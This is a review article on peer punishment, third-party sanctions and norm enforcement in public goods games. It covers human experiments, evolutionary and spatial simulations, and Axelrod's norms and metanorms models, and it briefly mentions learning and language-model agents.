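# Peer punishment, third-party sanctions and norm enforcement among learning agents

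## Norms, social dilemmas and the forms of punishment

Norm enforcement is what members of a group do to keep a rule in force, chiefly by penalizing those who break it. Modern states leave much of this work to police and courts, but people also do a good deal of it informally, as when colleagues stop doing favours for a shirker or traders refuse a cheat's business. Economists study informal enforcement by giving people real money and letting them fine each other. Since 1986, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simulation of norms, researchers have also studied it in populations of artificial agents, which now include programs that learn by trial and error and programs built on large language models. Part of the interest is practical. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, note that voluntary enforcement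 may suit peer-to-peer networks and similar systems, where agents cannot agree on a central punisher they all trust or interact too fast for one to keep up.

Axelrod's definition of a norm includes punishment. As quoted in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005), a norm exists to the extent that people mostly behave in a particular way and "are often punished when seen not to be acting in this way". A habit that people can drop without being punished is therefore not a norm. Norms can be stronger or weaker, since both the behaviour and the punishment vary in degree. The definition does not require a norm to be good.

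The most studied norms are those for cooperating in a social dilemma, where each member of a group gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. The usual examples are keeping to fishing quotas and paying taxes. A member who doesn't cooperate is called a defector or free rider.

### The public goods game

The standard laboratory version of a social dilemma is the public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each, and each decides, without seeing what the others do, how many to keep and how many to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, whoever paid. Each token paid in therefore returns 0.4 to every player, the payer included. The group gains by it (1.6 tokens for one) and the payer loses (0.4 for one). A player who pays in *c* tokens ends the round with

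20 − *c* + 0.4 × (everything the four players paid in).

If players either pay in all 20 tokens or nothing, the possible results are these:

| Number of defectors | Each contributor ends with | Each defector ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | – |
| 1 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 4 | – | 20 |

A player who switches from contributing everything to contributing nothing gains 12 tokens, or 0.6 for each token withheld, whatever the other three do. If all four therefore contribute nothing, each ends with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have had if everyone had contributed everything.

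In a second stage, the players see what everyone contributed, and each may buy punishment points against any of the others. A point costs the buyer one token and takes three from the target. This is peer punishment, in which a member gives up some of their own payoff to reduce another's. Four points reduce the lone defector's payoff from 44 to 32, exactly what contributing would have earned, so defecting brings neither a gain nor a loss. A fifth point lowers the payoff to 29, which makes defecting a loss. Smaller offences need proportionally fewer points. Someone who withholds ten tokens gains six, and three points are enough to deter that. One contributor can buy all the points or several can share them, but anyone who buys points ends the round with less than a contributor who buys none.

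### Outsiders, funds and exclusion

In the public goods game, every contributor loses when another player defects, so the punishers are also victims. Third-party punishment comes from someone the violation did not harm, so experiments on it need an outsider. *The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) describes one such experiment. One person has 100 money units and can give any number of them to a second person, who has none. A third person, with 50 units, watches and can pay to punish the first at the same rate, with each unit spent removing three. Among these onlookers, 55 per cent punished gifts of less than half, and they punished smaller gifts more heavily. Between 70 and 80 per cent of recipients expected them to punish such gifts.

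Whether outsiders punish a defector also depends on what the other player did. *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order* (Gächter, 2014) reports on a prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with an onlooker who could punish either. Onlookers punished a defector in 46 per cent of cases if the other player had cooperated and in 21 per cent if both had defected. They almost never punished either player when both had cooperated. These onlookers seem to have enforced a rule closer to "do not exploit a cooperator" than to "cooperate".

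A group can also organise punishment in advance through pool punishment, in which members pay into a fund for punishing violators, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. Members pay even in rounds when everybody contributes to the public good, whereas a peer punisher pays only when there is somebody to punish. But as Dasgupta and Musolesi point out, pool punishment makes it possible to see which members are not paying for enforcement even when nobody has broken the underlying rule.

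Exclusion is a fourth form of punishment, and it need not involve a fine. The group shuts the offender out, or individual members choose other partners. This can leave the remaining members better off. Suppose the three contributors in the example expel the defector and the multiplier stays at 1.6. Their 60 tokens become 96, so each gets 32 instead of 24, and the expelled player is left with the original 20. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* reports this effect from a set of simulations, where removing a free rider helps the remaining members at once because the free rider no longer takes a share of the proceeds. This advantage assumes that a smaller group produces just as much per token. If the work needs four people, expelling one of them may hurt the group more than any of the other punishments would.

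### What people do

The human baseline is an experiment on "altruistic punishment" that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Participants played six rounds of a public goods game without punishment and six with it. In every round the experimenters put each participant in a group of entirely new people, and they ruled out any later contact with earlier partners. If punishment led a free rider to contribute more, only strangers would benefit, so a player who cared only about money would never pay to punish. The other players, knowing this, would ignore the threat, and contributions should be the same with or without punishment.

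Yet Gächter reports that more than 80 per cent of the participants punished somebody at least once, and that in each of the six rounds, worse free riding drew more punishment. An earlier study by the same pair, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), also found that the further a player fell below the group's standard, the heavier the punishment. Those who contributed more also spent more on punishing.

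In *Punish or perish?* (2007), the mathematician Karl Sigmund summarises contributions in the 2002 experiment and an earlier one by Fehr and Gächter. Players contributed slightly more than half of their tokens on average without punishment, and close to 60 per cent with it. Over the rounds, contributions then fell when players could not punish and rose quickly to almost 100 per cent when they could.

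The decline in contributions can be explained without assuming that most people are selfish. In an experiment that Gächter and two colleagues ran in 2001, about half the participants were conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more, and about 30 per cent were free riders whatever the others did. Fehr and Fischbacher describe how contributions could then fall. Players who expect the others to contribute 80 per cent contribute perhaps 50 themselves. Having seen 50, they expect 50 and give about 30, and the decline continues. In this way, a small minority of selfish players can reduce a willing majority's contributions to zero. If players can target punishment at individuals, a minority of determined punishers can in theory make a selfish majority cooperate.

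The example follows the typical game as Gächter describes it, with four players, 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6, and takes its one-for-three rate from the 2002 experiment. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, ran six rounds of the same design with changing groups and print the same payoffs of 32, 44 and 24. Their results are a useful check on Sigmund's "almost 100 per cent". The 182 participants, all men at a German university, contributed an average of 13 of their 20 tokens, and three quarters of them punished a lower contributor at least once. On average, they spent about 1.2 tokens a round on such punishment. Each token spent takes away three, so the average player lost about 3.7 tokens a round, compared with the roughly 4.2 gained by holding back seven. These averages don't show who was punished or how heavily, but they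 suggest that people punish slightly less than is needed to cancel the gain from holding back.

Sigmund points out that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in those without it, because the fines and the cost of imposing them exceeded the gains from cooperation. The hope is that punishment becomes rare once everyone contributes and remains only as a threat, but six rounds is a short time to see that happen.

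### Three kinds of learning agent

People who take part in laboratory experiments are already willing to punish. Gächter attributes this willingness to anger at free riders, a dislike of ending up behind others, and a wish to answer bad intentions in kind. Artificial agents must acquire it in some other way. Researchers use three kinds of agent, which differ greatly in where this willingness comes from and in what "learning" means.

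In an evolutionary simulation, each agent keeps a fixed strategy, and learning happens through changes in the make-up of the population. Strategies that earn more leave more copies in the next generation, and random mutation supplies new ones. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, built a model of this kind for the public goods game. Each agent has a number of tokens it will contribute and a propensity to punish. It spends more on punishing another agent the further that agent's contribution falls short of its own, a rule taken from laboratory data. The agents started with purely self-regarding preferences, but an aversion to ending up behind others came to dominate the population. This result depends on the model's measure of fitness, which is an agent's payoff relative to the others', so agents who fall behind leave fewer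 copies by construction.

Relative scoring also changes how much punishment it takes to deter defection, so whether a norm holds can depend on whom agents compare themselves with. In the earlier example, the defector with five points against them holds 29 tokens. That is less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing, but the contributors in their group hold 24 or less. If agents copy whoever did best in their own group, they will copy the defector. It takes eight points to push the defector below the average contributor, once the contributors have paid for the points. If agents instead compare themselves with the whole population, and most groups are full of contributors earning 32, five points are enough.

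A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise its own reward, ignoring what others earn. In the simplest version, it keeps an estimate of the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. After every round, it moves the estimate for the action it took slightly towards the reward it received. For such an agent, the threshold is an average of four points per defection. If five points arrive only half the time, defection costs 7.5 tokens on average and gains 12, so the learner will settle on defecting. Punishment at that strength has to follow more than 80 per cent of defections before the estimates favour cooperation. The punishers are learning too, and they bear the cost of punishing immediately, while any reward comes later, through a change in somebody else's behaviour.

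A rule that would last once everybody followed it may never emerge among agents that learn from scratch. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma under a shared reputation scheme. Stability analysis had marked the scheme as good for cooperation, but the agents still ended up in poor, uncooperative outcomes, because the analysis tests whether cooperation would last once established and not whether agents can reach it by trial and error. Dasgupta and Musolesi also warn that many studies of punishment let agents punish only defectors. This is a convenient simplification, but it decides in advance whom the agents learn to punish.

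A language-model agent receives the rules of the game and a record of earlier rounds as text, and its reply is its move. The model itself normally does not change between rounds. If it contributes more after being fined, that is because the fine appears in its input, and deleting the history would return it to where it began. The tokens are not a reward in the reinforcement-learning sense either, since losing 15 of them only adds a line to that text. The agent's response to that line depends on its training, first on a huge body of human writing that is full of opinions about freeloaders and very likely includes accounts of this game, and then on how to respond to instructions. Such an agent may punish a free rider in the first round with no experience of the consequences, which neither of the other kinds of agent could do unless a programmer had built it in. It may also respond differently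 to the word "fine" than to "deduction points", though the payoffs are identical. Five points against a defector deter it only if the model works out that the penalty outweighs the gain from defecting, or has learned from human writing to behave as though it does.

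## Who pays for punishing: second-order free-riding

If one of the three contributors in the running example buys five punishment points against the defector, that contributor ends the round with 19 tokens, while the other two keep 24. If the punishment works, all three benefit, but only the buyer has paid for it. Cooperating while leaving others to pay for punishment is second-order free-riding. It arises because enforcement is itself a public good, so members who don't pay for it benefit as much as those who do.

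### Why punishers disappear

Let punishing one defector cost the punisher an amount γ. Then, in any group,

punisher's payoff = non-punishing contributor's payoff − γ × (number of defectors in the group).

Punishers and other contributors pay the same into the pot and take the same share out, so their earnings differ only by what punishers spend on punishing. That gap does not depend on the size of the fine, so a heavier fine helps punishers only if it makes defectors rarer. When groups of *N* form at random in a population of *M* agents, of whom *Y* defect, a punisher meets (*N* − 1) × *Y* / (*M* − 1) defectors on average. Suppose 100 agents play the example in groups of four, and each punisher spends five tokens on every defector it meets. If 33 agents defect, a punisher meets an average of one defector a round and earns five tokens less than the other contributors. If three defect, it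 earns about half a token less. If nobody defects, both kinds of contributor earn 32 tokens.

Among agents that copy whoever earns more, punishers therefore decline relative to other contributors as long as there are defectors to punish. Once the defectors are gone, both kinds of contributor earn the same, and their numbers change only by chance (neutral drift). In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) calculate that if one agent in a population of *M* punishers stops punishing, its strategy has a 1/*M* chance of eventually replacing punishment. This is unlikely in a large population, but mutation keeps supplying new non-punishers, and copying higher earners does not reduce their numbers.

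In the example, defecting gains 12 tokens and each punisher in the group takes 15 from a defector, so defection becomes profitable again when fewer than about 27 of the 100 agents punish. Everyone is still contributing at that point, so there is no warning. The next agent to try defecting earns more than the rest, others copy it, and the remaining punishers have to spend tokens punishing a growing number of defectors. Drift can also turn a population of plain contributors into punishers, but defectors usually take over first.

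Axelrod's remedy was to punish those who fail to punish. But an agent can then free-ride by punishing defectors and not those who fail to punish them, and the same problem recurs at every higher level. The remedy also needs defectors, because an agent reveals that it won't punish only when there is somebody to punish. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, which surveys the proposed solutions, adds that people do not really seem to use higher-order punishment, although in theory it might require an even smaller sacrifice.

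A few surviving defectors may therefore be useful. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, remark on the irony that a group can sustain cooperation better if it does not eliminate every free rider. Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, found a model in which unconditional defectors stably coexist with agents who combine costly punishment with rules for returning and passing on help. The defectors' presence stops agents who help everybody and punish nobody from taking over.

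One objection is that punishers may recover what they spend. *When Punishment Pays* concludes that, when the same players meet repeatedly under conditions typical of economic experiments, punishing is in the punisher's own interest, so no second-order dilemma arises. The running example supports the first of these claims. If the defector reforms and contributes 20 tokens, each of the others receives eight more per round, so the punisher recovers its five tokens within one round. But the two contributors who didn't punish also receive the eight, so a player earns more by punishing than by tolerating a defector, and more still if someone else punishes. Whether that counts as a dilemma depends on how agents learn. A reinforcement learner, which responds only to its own reward, could in principle discover that punishing is profitable, but agents that copy the highest earner will still copy the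 contributors who didn't punish. In groups that change every round, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the punisher recovers nothing.

### Competition between groups

In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson proposed that punishers could spread because groups that contain them do better than groups that don't. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (Shin, Vallury and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds the 2003 model with its original parameter values. One of the 128 groups starts with only punishers and the rest with only defectors. In each simulated year, members contribute or defect (cooperators defect by mistake 2 per cent of the time), punishers fine those who did not contribute, and everybody may copy an agent with a higher payoff, 99 times in 100 from their own group. Then a few randomly chosen groups each face a rival group, and the winner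 takes over the loser. A group of cooperators always beats a group of defectors, and two equally cooperative groups have even chances.

The model works because the disadvantage of punishing shrinks as defection becomes rare, while the disadvantage of contributing doesn't. In a group without punishers, a contributor's payoff is always 0.2 lower than a defector's, however many others contribute. A punisher's payoff is lower than a plain contributor's by 0.2 times the fraction of defectors, which is 0.004 when the only defections are the 2 per cent made by mistake. Contests between groups are rare (a group has a 1.5 per cent chance of being paired in any year), but their weak effect is enough to offset 0.004. Once punishers form about a quarter of the group, contributing becomes worthwhile, because a defector then loses more from punishment than it gains by not contributing.

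All this depends on groups staying different from one another. If agents often copied outsiders, the groups would grow alike, and a contest between them would favour no group. Because the simulation starts with one group already full of punishers, it can show how punishment spreads but not how the first such group came about.

### Neighbours on a grid

Punishment can also survive without conquest between groups if agents stay in fixed places. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, placed agents on a square grid where each one plays only with its nearest neighbours, in overlapping groups of five, and copies only them. At first defectors spread almost everywhere, leaving scattered islands of contributors, some of whom punish. Inside an island nobody defects, so punishers and plain contributors earn the same, and random copying soon makes each small island all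 of one kind. The two kinds then face the defectors separately. Islands of punishers grow if the fine is high enough, while islands of plain contributors, the second-order free riders, shrink and disappear.

On a grid, drift helps the punishers survive, although it works against them in a population where everyone mixes. It separates plain contributors from punishers, so the plain contributors can no longer benefit from the punishers' work. Helbing and colleagues used a multiplier of 3.8, at which plain contributors on such a grid can only just survive unaided (they need more than 3.74). With a contribution of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.1, the punishers also eliminated the defectors once the fine exceeded about 0.33.

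Helbing and colleagues also tried punishers who don't contribute themselves but still fine other defectors. These agents cover the cost of punishing with what they save by not contributing. They can spread in alliance with contributors who don't punish, but only if the cost of punishing is very low (below 0.095 at the same multiplier). Because they also fine each other, they died out when the fine was high enough, and cooperation fell back to its level without punishment.

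These results depend on agents having fixed neighbours and copying them. Helbing and colleagues note that in a population that mixes freely, adding punishers does not stop defectors from spreading. A grid may describe farmers along an irrigation canal quite well, but traders in an online market, who meet new partners all the time, are closer to the mixed population.

### The option to stand aside

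*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) shows how punishers can establish themselves in a mixed population without contests between groups. Its simulation draws five agents at a time from a population of 100 and offers them a public goods game with a multiplier of three. Agents can decline to play and receive a safe income of 1, which is more than the 0 each participant gets if all defect but less than the 2 each gets if all contribute.

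Even without punishers, this option produces a cycle. When most agents contribute, defectors earn more and spread. When most defect, standing aside earns more. When most stand aside, the few who take part play in very small groups. In a group of two, a contributed token returns 1.5 to its contributor, so contributing is profitable and contributors come back. Groups then grow until defecting earns more again, and the cycle repeats.

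Punishers can enter the cycle when most agents stand aside, because the groups are then small and contain few defectors to fine. Once punishers are common, they are hard to displace: a lone non-punisher had only a 1 per cent chance of taking over a population of punishers, whereas a lone defector had an 8 per cent chance of taking over a population of plain contributors. In the long run the population consisted of punishers 72 per cent of the time, plain contributors 14 per cent, agents standing aside 9 per cent and defectors 5 per cent. When Hauert and colleagues made participation compulsory, the population consisted of defectors all the time, except at high mutation rates, where a steady supply of new defectors kept the punishers active and stopped plain contributors from undermining them.

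Optional participation does not prevent drift. Punishers still lose their dominance from time to time, but the cycle gives them a way back that a compulsory game lacks. Fining contributors who did not punish made hardly any difference, because punishers, plain contributors and defectors were rarely all present together, so the failure to punish went unseen. Fining those who opted out made the punishers' dominance more stable once it existed but harder to establish, and the share of time they dominated fell from 72 to 40 per cent.

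The model applies only where agents have a real alternative to taking part, and Hauert and colleagues give the climate as a case where nobody can opt out. Shin and colleagues found a further limit when they added the option to Boyd's competing groups. It lowered cooperation in groups of 20 to 60 agents, whatever the payoff for standing aside. In groups of 80 to 120 it helped, but only when that payoff was between 0.8 and 1.0. Universal defection gives each agent 1.0 in that model, so the option helped only when it was worse than universal defection and could attract mainly defectors who were being fined. Hauert and colleagues assume the reverse, that standing aside is better than universal defection.

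Agents who stay out may also affect those who take part. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) finds that whether the option to stay out supports punishers depends critically on whether non-participants add to the public good or damage it. According to *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021), earlier work showed that letting agents punish contributors as well brings back the cycle and reduces cooperation considerably.

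### A fund that fines those who don't pay

Pool punishment counters drift because contributors who don't pay for punishment can be identified even when nobody defects. Sigmund and colleagues modelled this in an optional public goods game with a contribution of 1, a multiplier of three and a fixed income of 1 for not taking part. A pool punisher also pays 0.7 into a fund, and each payment adds 0.7 to the fine on every free rider in the group. If the fund also fines contributors who did not pay into it, a lone non-payer among four payers saves 0.7 but is fined 2.8. Not paying therefore lowers a player's payoff, whereas declining to punish peers makes no difference to it when nobody defects.

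The table gives the long-run share of time in which the population consists of punishers. The values come from applying the formulas of Sigmund and colleagues to a population of 100. These formulas assume that agents always copy an agent with a higher payoff and that mutations are very rare.

| Punishers available | Only defectors fined | Second-order free riders fined too |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 94% | 94% |
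| Pool punishers | 14% | 100% |
| Both kinds | peer 95%, pool 0.3% | pool 100% |

Pool punishment depends on fines for second-order free riders, but peer punishment does not. Without those fines, a pool punisher always earns less than a contributor who doesn't punish, even when there are no defectors. A peer punisher earns the same as that contributor when there are no defectors. When second-order free riders are fined, the population settles on pool punishment and stays there. Both kinds of punishment still require participation to be optional. When the game was compulsory, Sigmund and colleagues found only free riders in the long run.

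Pool punishment's stability reduces what agents earn. When everybody contributes and nobody needs punishing, agents earn 2 each under peer punishment but 1.3 under pool punishment, because they still pay into the fund. Agents would earn 1 by standing aside, so the fund uses up 70 per cent of their gain from cooperating. If the fee had been higher than 1, the fund could not have become established.

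Sasaki and colleagues find a circularity in funds that fine people for not paying into them. Such a fund needs a rule that not paying is wrong, but the rule has no force until the fund exists to back it. Sigmund and colleagues leave open how a fund gets set up and who monitors the people who run it.

In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, Perc (2012) asked whether the payments would cover the cost of the fines. He put the fund on a square grid of the kind that Helbing and colleagues used, where punishment can survive without the option to stand aside. Each punisher pays 1 into the fund. A defector loses the full fine, and a plain contributor, who does not pay into the fund, loses a fraction of it, which Perc set at one half. He tested fines of 1.99 and 2.01. After 100 rounds of updating, the two grids looked alike. After 10,000, plain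 contributors had eliminated the punishers at 1.99, and punishers had eliminated the plain contributors at 2.01. Some defectors survived in both.

The two kinds of contributor differ only in what they lose: a punisher loses the fee of 1, and a plain contributor loses half the fine. These losses are equal at a fine of 2. At any other fine, the kind that loses less spreads until the other is gone. In general, the switch comes where a plain contributor's loss from fines equals the punisher's fee. It is abrupt because the model levies fines everywhere on the grid, however few punishers remain to fund them, a simplification that Perc acknowledges. If fewer punishers meant fewer fines, the outcome would depend on how many punishers there were at the start, and a slightly higher fine might not rescue a fund already short of money.

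Perc also worked out when the fund breaks even, assuming that imposing a fine costs the fund as much as the offender loses. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 2, the fund stays solvent if at most a third of the agents defect. With a fine just above 1, almost half can defect. But the fund was never solvent while any plain contributors survived, because they had driven out the punishers who financed it. He concludes that second-order free riders endanger such an institution more than defectors do.

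*Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011), which Perc cites as an alternative treatment, reaches the milder conclusion that pool punishers can survive on a grid even if nobody fines the contributors who don't pay into the fund. This is compatible with Perc's result, which concerns whether the fund covers its costs rather than whether the strategy survives. In Perc's model, fines protect every part of the grid equally, so punishers gain nothing from being next to one another.

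### Sharing and rationing the work

Sometimes a group can avoid the cost of punishing, for instance by refusing to help an offender instead of fining them. When punishing is costly, the group can spread the cost over more members. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, drew punishers by lot from the contributors in each group. If there is at least one punisher, every defector pays a fine, and the punishers split a cost equal to the total of the fines. A lone punisher facing four defectors therefore loses four times as much as each defector.

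In a population that mixes freely, the lottery turned the dilemma into a coordination game, in which agents do best by doing what most others do. Everybody ended up contributing if enough agents contributed at the start, and defecting otherwise. A larger range of starting points led to defection, so the lottery may preserve a cooperative majority but cannot create one from a few contributors.

On a grid, with a multiplier of four and a fine of 2, Chen and colleagues found that defectors survived when nobody punished, took over when every contributor punished, and died out when each contributor had an even chance of being picked to punish. At the edge of a cooperative area, where most of the defectors are, constant punishing left contributors with very low payoffs, while taking turns kept their payoffs high enough for others to copy them. In a related test, a mixture of contributors who always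 punished and contributors who never did failed because the two kinds separated and defectors could beat each of them alone. In Helbing and colleagues' model, the same separation allowed the punishers to survive. The results probably differ because punishers in Chen's model lose as much payoff as they take away, while those in Helbing's could lose a third of what the fine removed.

The lottery works only if whoever it picks is willing to punish. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no contributor refuses to pay, so they have shown how to make punishment affordable but not how to get anyone to take a turn. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* goes further by letting the probability of punishing evolve. If one punisher is enough to bring a free rider into line, a group of 25 whose members each punish 10 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance that at least one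 will act. In the running example, this would cut each member's average cost per defector from five tokens to half a token. Willingness to punish fell as groups grew, but it stayed high enough to produce cooperation rates near 95 per cent. An agent that punished only 5 per cent of the time would still save tokens at the others' expense, but far fewer than before.

The other way to reduce the cost of punishment is to punish only where it does the most good. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) had two kinds of punisher compete on a grid with plain contributors and defectors. One kind always imposed the same fine. The other doubled both the fine and its own cost in any group where at least half the members contributed, so in a group of five it bore the doubled cost for at most two defectors. In a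 second version, it doubled both where contributors were in the minority, and so bore the doubled cost for three or four defectors.

With a multiplier of 2.5 and a cost of 0.4 per fine, defectors stopped prevailing at a fine of about 0.46 when punishers escalated in cooperative groups, and at about 0.54 when they escalated in uncooperative ones. Lee and colleagues present this 15 per cent gap as a saving over uniform fines, although 0.54 is the threshold for the second kind of escalation. That threshold is probably close to what uniform fines would need, because in that case the escalating punishers nearly died out and punishers with a fixed fine drove out the defectors. The saving also depends on the starting arrangement. When the agents began in blocks of one kind, the second threshold fell to about 0.51 and the gap shrank to 10 per cent.

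At a multiplier of 2.5, neither version could sustain punishment at a cost above about 0.7. Lowering the cost did not always eliminate those who left punishment to others. With a multiplier of 4 and a cost of 0.9, contributors could survive among defectors without help from punishers. In one run with these settings, the grid ended with 50 per cent plain contributors, 45 per cent defectors and about 4 per cent punishers, nearly all of whom adjusted their fines.

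## Axelrod's norms and metanorms games and their replication

Axelrod proposed metanorms in 1986 as an answer to second-order free-riding and tried the idea in two small simulations, which other researchers have since rebuilt and extended. In his paper, *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, he notes that scholars define norms by expectations, values or behaviour. He chose behaviour, which suits a simulation because a programmer can count how often agents defect and punish.

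### The norms game

The first simulation has 20 agents. Each has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, and each trait takes one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The starting values are random.

In every round, each agent gets one opportunity to defect. The program draws a number *S* at random between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given agent will see the defection. The agent knows *S* and defects if its boldness is greater than *S*. An agent with a boldness of 3/7 therefore takes three opportunities in seven, the ones least likely to be seen. Every agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its vengefulness.

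| Event | Payoff to the agent that acts | Payoff to others |
|---|---|---|
| An agent defects | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| An agent punishes a defector | −2 | −9 for the defector |

Each agent loses 16 a round if everyone defects and nobody punishes, and gets 0 if nobody defects. When an agent with a boldness of 3/7 defects, about four others see it on average, and if all four punish, the agent gains 3 and loses 36.

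A generation lasts four rounds. At its end, agents whose total payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program keeps the population at 20, though Axelrod did not specify how. It stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when an agent is copied.

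Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with little of either, and one with high vengefulness and low boldness, meaning the norm was working. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse. In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) tracked the traits across generations and found that the three outcomes are mostly stages of one process. Boldness falls first, because most agents still punish. Vengefulness falls next, because punishers lose more payoff than they gain. The population then has little of either trait until a mutation produces a bold agent, which nobody punishes and whose descendants take over. All ten of their runs of a million generations ended in collapse. Galan and Izquierdo ran the game 1,000 times for up to a million generations and also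 found that the norm almost always collapsed.

### Adding the metanorm

In the second simulation, an agent that sees a defection and does not punish it can itself be punished. Each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the non-punisher sees this failure with the same chance *S*. An agent that sees it may metapunish, again with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The metapunisher then loses 2 points and the non-punisher loses 9. Agents are not punished for failing to metapunish.

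A single trait controls both kinds of punishment. Axelrod thought this essential: "The trick, of course, is to link the two kinds of vengefulness." Otherwise, he argued, an agent might first stop metapunishing and then, once others had stopped too, stop punishing defectors.

The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs of 100 generations. He concluded that metanorms "can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough". He also discussed other supports for norms, including law, reputation, and the dominance of one group over another.

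### Why the norm can hold, and why it slips

Galan and Izquierdo worked out the payoff that an agent can expect in one round. An agent with boldness *b* defects whenever *S* is below *b*. The chance that it defects and a particular agent sees it is the integral of *S* from 0 to *b*, which is *b*²/2. For a metapunishment, one agent must see the defection and another must see the lapse. The chance of both is the integral of *S*², which is *b*³/3. In the norms game, the expected payoff of agent *i* is therefore

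3*bᵢ* − Σ*bⱼ* − 9 × (*bᵢ*²/2) × Σ*vⱼ* − 2*vᵢ* × Σ(*bⱼ*²/2),

where *v* is vengefulness and each sum runs over the 19 other agents. The four terms are the gain from defecting, the harm from others' defections, the punishment received and the cost of punishing. The metanorm subtracts

9(1 − *vᵢ*) × ΣΣ(*bⱼ*³/3)*vₖ* + 2*vᵢ* × ΣΣ(*bⱼ*³/3)(1 − *vₖ*),

where *j* is a defector and *k* is any of the 18 agents other than *i* and *j*. The first part is what *i* loses when *k* catches it ignoring *j*'s defection, and the second is what *i* spends on metapunishing *k* for the same lapse.

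Suppose now that all agents are equally bold and fully vengeful (*v* = 1). If one mutant becomes slightly bolder, its own payoff changes at a rate of 3 − 171*b*, because it gains 3 from each extra defection and 19 agents stand ready to take 9 each. Every other agent's payoff changes at a rate of −1 − 2*b*, because the defections hurt and punishing them costs something. Since agents spread by doing better than the others, the difference decides the outcome:

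(3 − 171*b*) − (−1 − 2*b*) = 4 − 169*b*.

When boldness *b* is below 4/169 (about 0.024), a bolder mutant does better than the rest, and above that value a more timid one does. Boldness should therefore settle at 4/169, or one defection in about 42 opportunities.

Whether full vengefulness is also stable depends on how often agents notice a failure to punish. Agents this timid defect only when *S* is tiny, so their few defections are very hard to see, and so are failures to punish them. At a boldness of 4/169, an agent that sees a defection and ignores it receives 0.28 metapunishments on average, which lower its payoff by about 2.6. Punishing would have lowered it by 2. The metanorm therefore makes punishing only slightly better than ignoring the defection, and slightly more timid agents would lose less by ignoring it.

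A mutant that becomes slightly more vengeful gains payoff relative to the others at a rate of 1,014*b*³ − 14.5*b*², where *b* is boldness. The first term is the benefit of escaping metapunishment, and the second is the loss from punishing. As boldness falls and defections become rare, the benefit shrinks faster than the loss. Extra vengefulness therefore raises the mutant's relative payoff only while boldness is above 14.5/1,014, or about 0.014. Without the metanorm, the cubic term disappears and extra vengefulness never raises the mutant's relative payoff.

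The norm is stable when the boldness at which agents settle is higher than the boldness needed to make punishing pay:

| Version of the game | Boldness at which agents settle if all punish | Boldness needed for punishing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Norms game | 0.024 | none is enough |
| Metanorms game, Axelrod's payoffs | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Metanorm payoffs divided by ten | 0.024 | 0.143 |
| Temptation of 10 instead of 3 | 0.065 | 0.014 |

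Metanorms make the other stable state, in which everyone is fully bold and nobody is vengeful, harder to leave. A lone vengeful mutant would have to punish the defectors it sees and also everyone it sees ignoring them. It would lose an average of 247 points a round by punishing, while each of the others would lose only 58.5 from its punishments. In the norms game, the mutant would lose 19 and each of the others would lose 4.5.

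### Longer runs and changed settings

Galan and Izquierdo also ran the metanorms game 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. At generation 100, where Axelrod had stopped, the norm held in almost every run. Collapses then became more common, and by the end the norm had collapsed in nearly 70 per cent of the runs, according to Mahmoud and colleagues.

Favourable initial conditions do not help in the long run either. Mutation can turn any population into any other in a single step, however unlikely, so the long-run share of time the simulation spends in each state does not depend on where it began. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a note on the mathematics of the simulation, adds that the starting point would matter if mutation stopped, because any population in which all agents had the same strategy would then never change. The 2010 analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found in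 practice that, without mutation, the first generation determined the result. Some populations settled on high vengefulness and high boldness, so agents kept defecting and kept punishing each other for it.

The collapse happens through neutral drift, the same process that removes peer punishers from a well-mixed population. The simulated agents cannot have a boldness of 0.024, because their values are multiples of 1/7. Among fully vengeful agents, one with a boldness of 1/7 loses an average of 1.3 a round while the others lose 0.16, so selection removes it and most agents end up with a boldness of 0. They then never defect, so vengefulness drifts and can fall far before a mutant defector appears.

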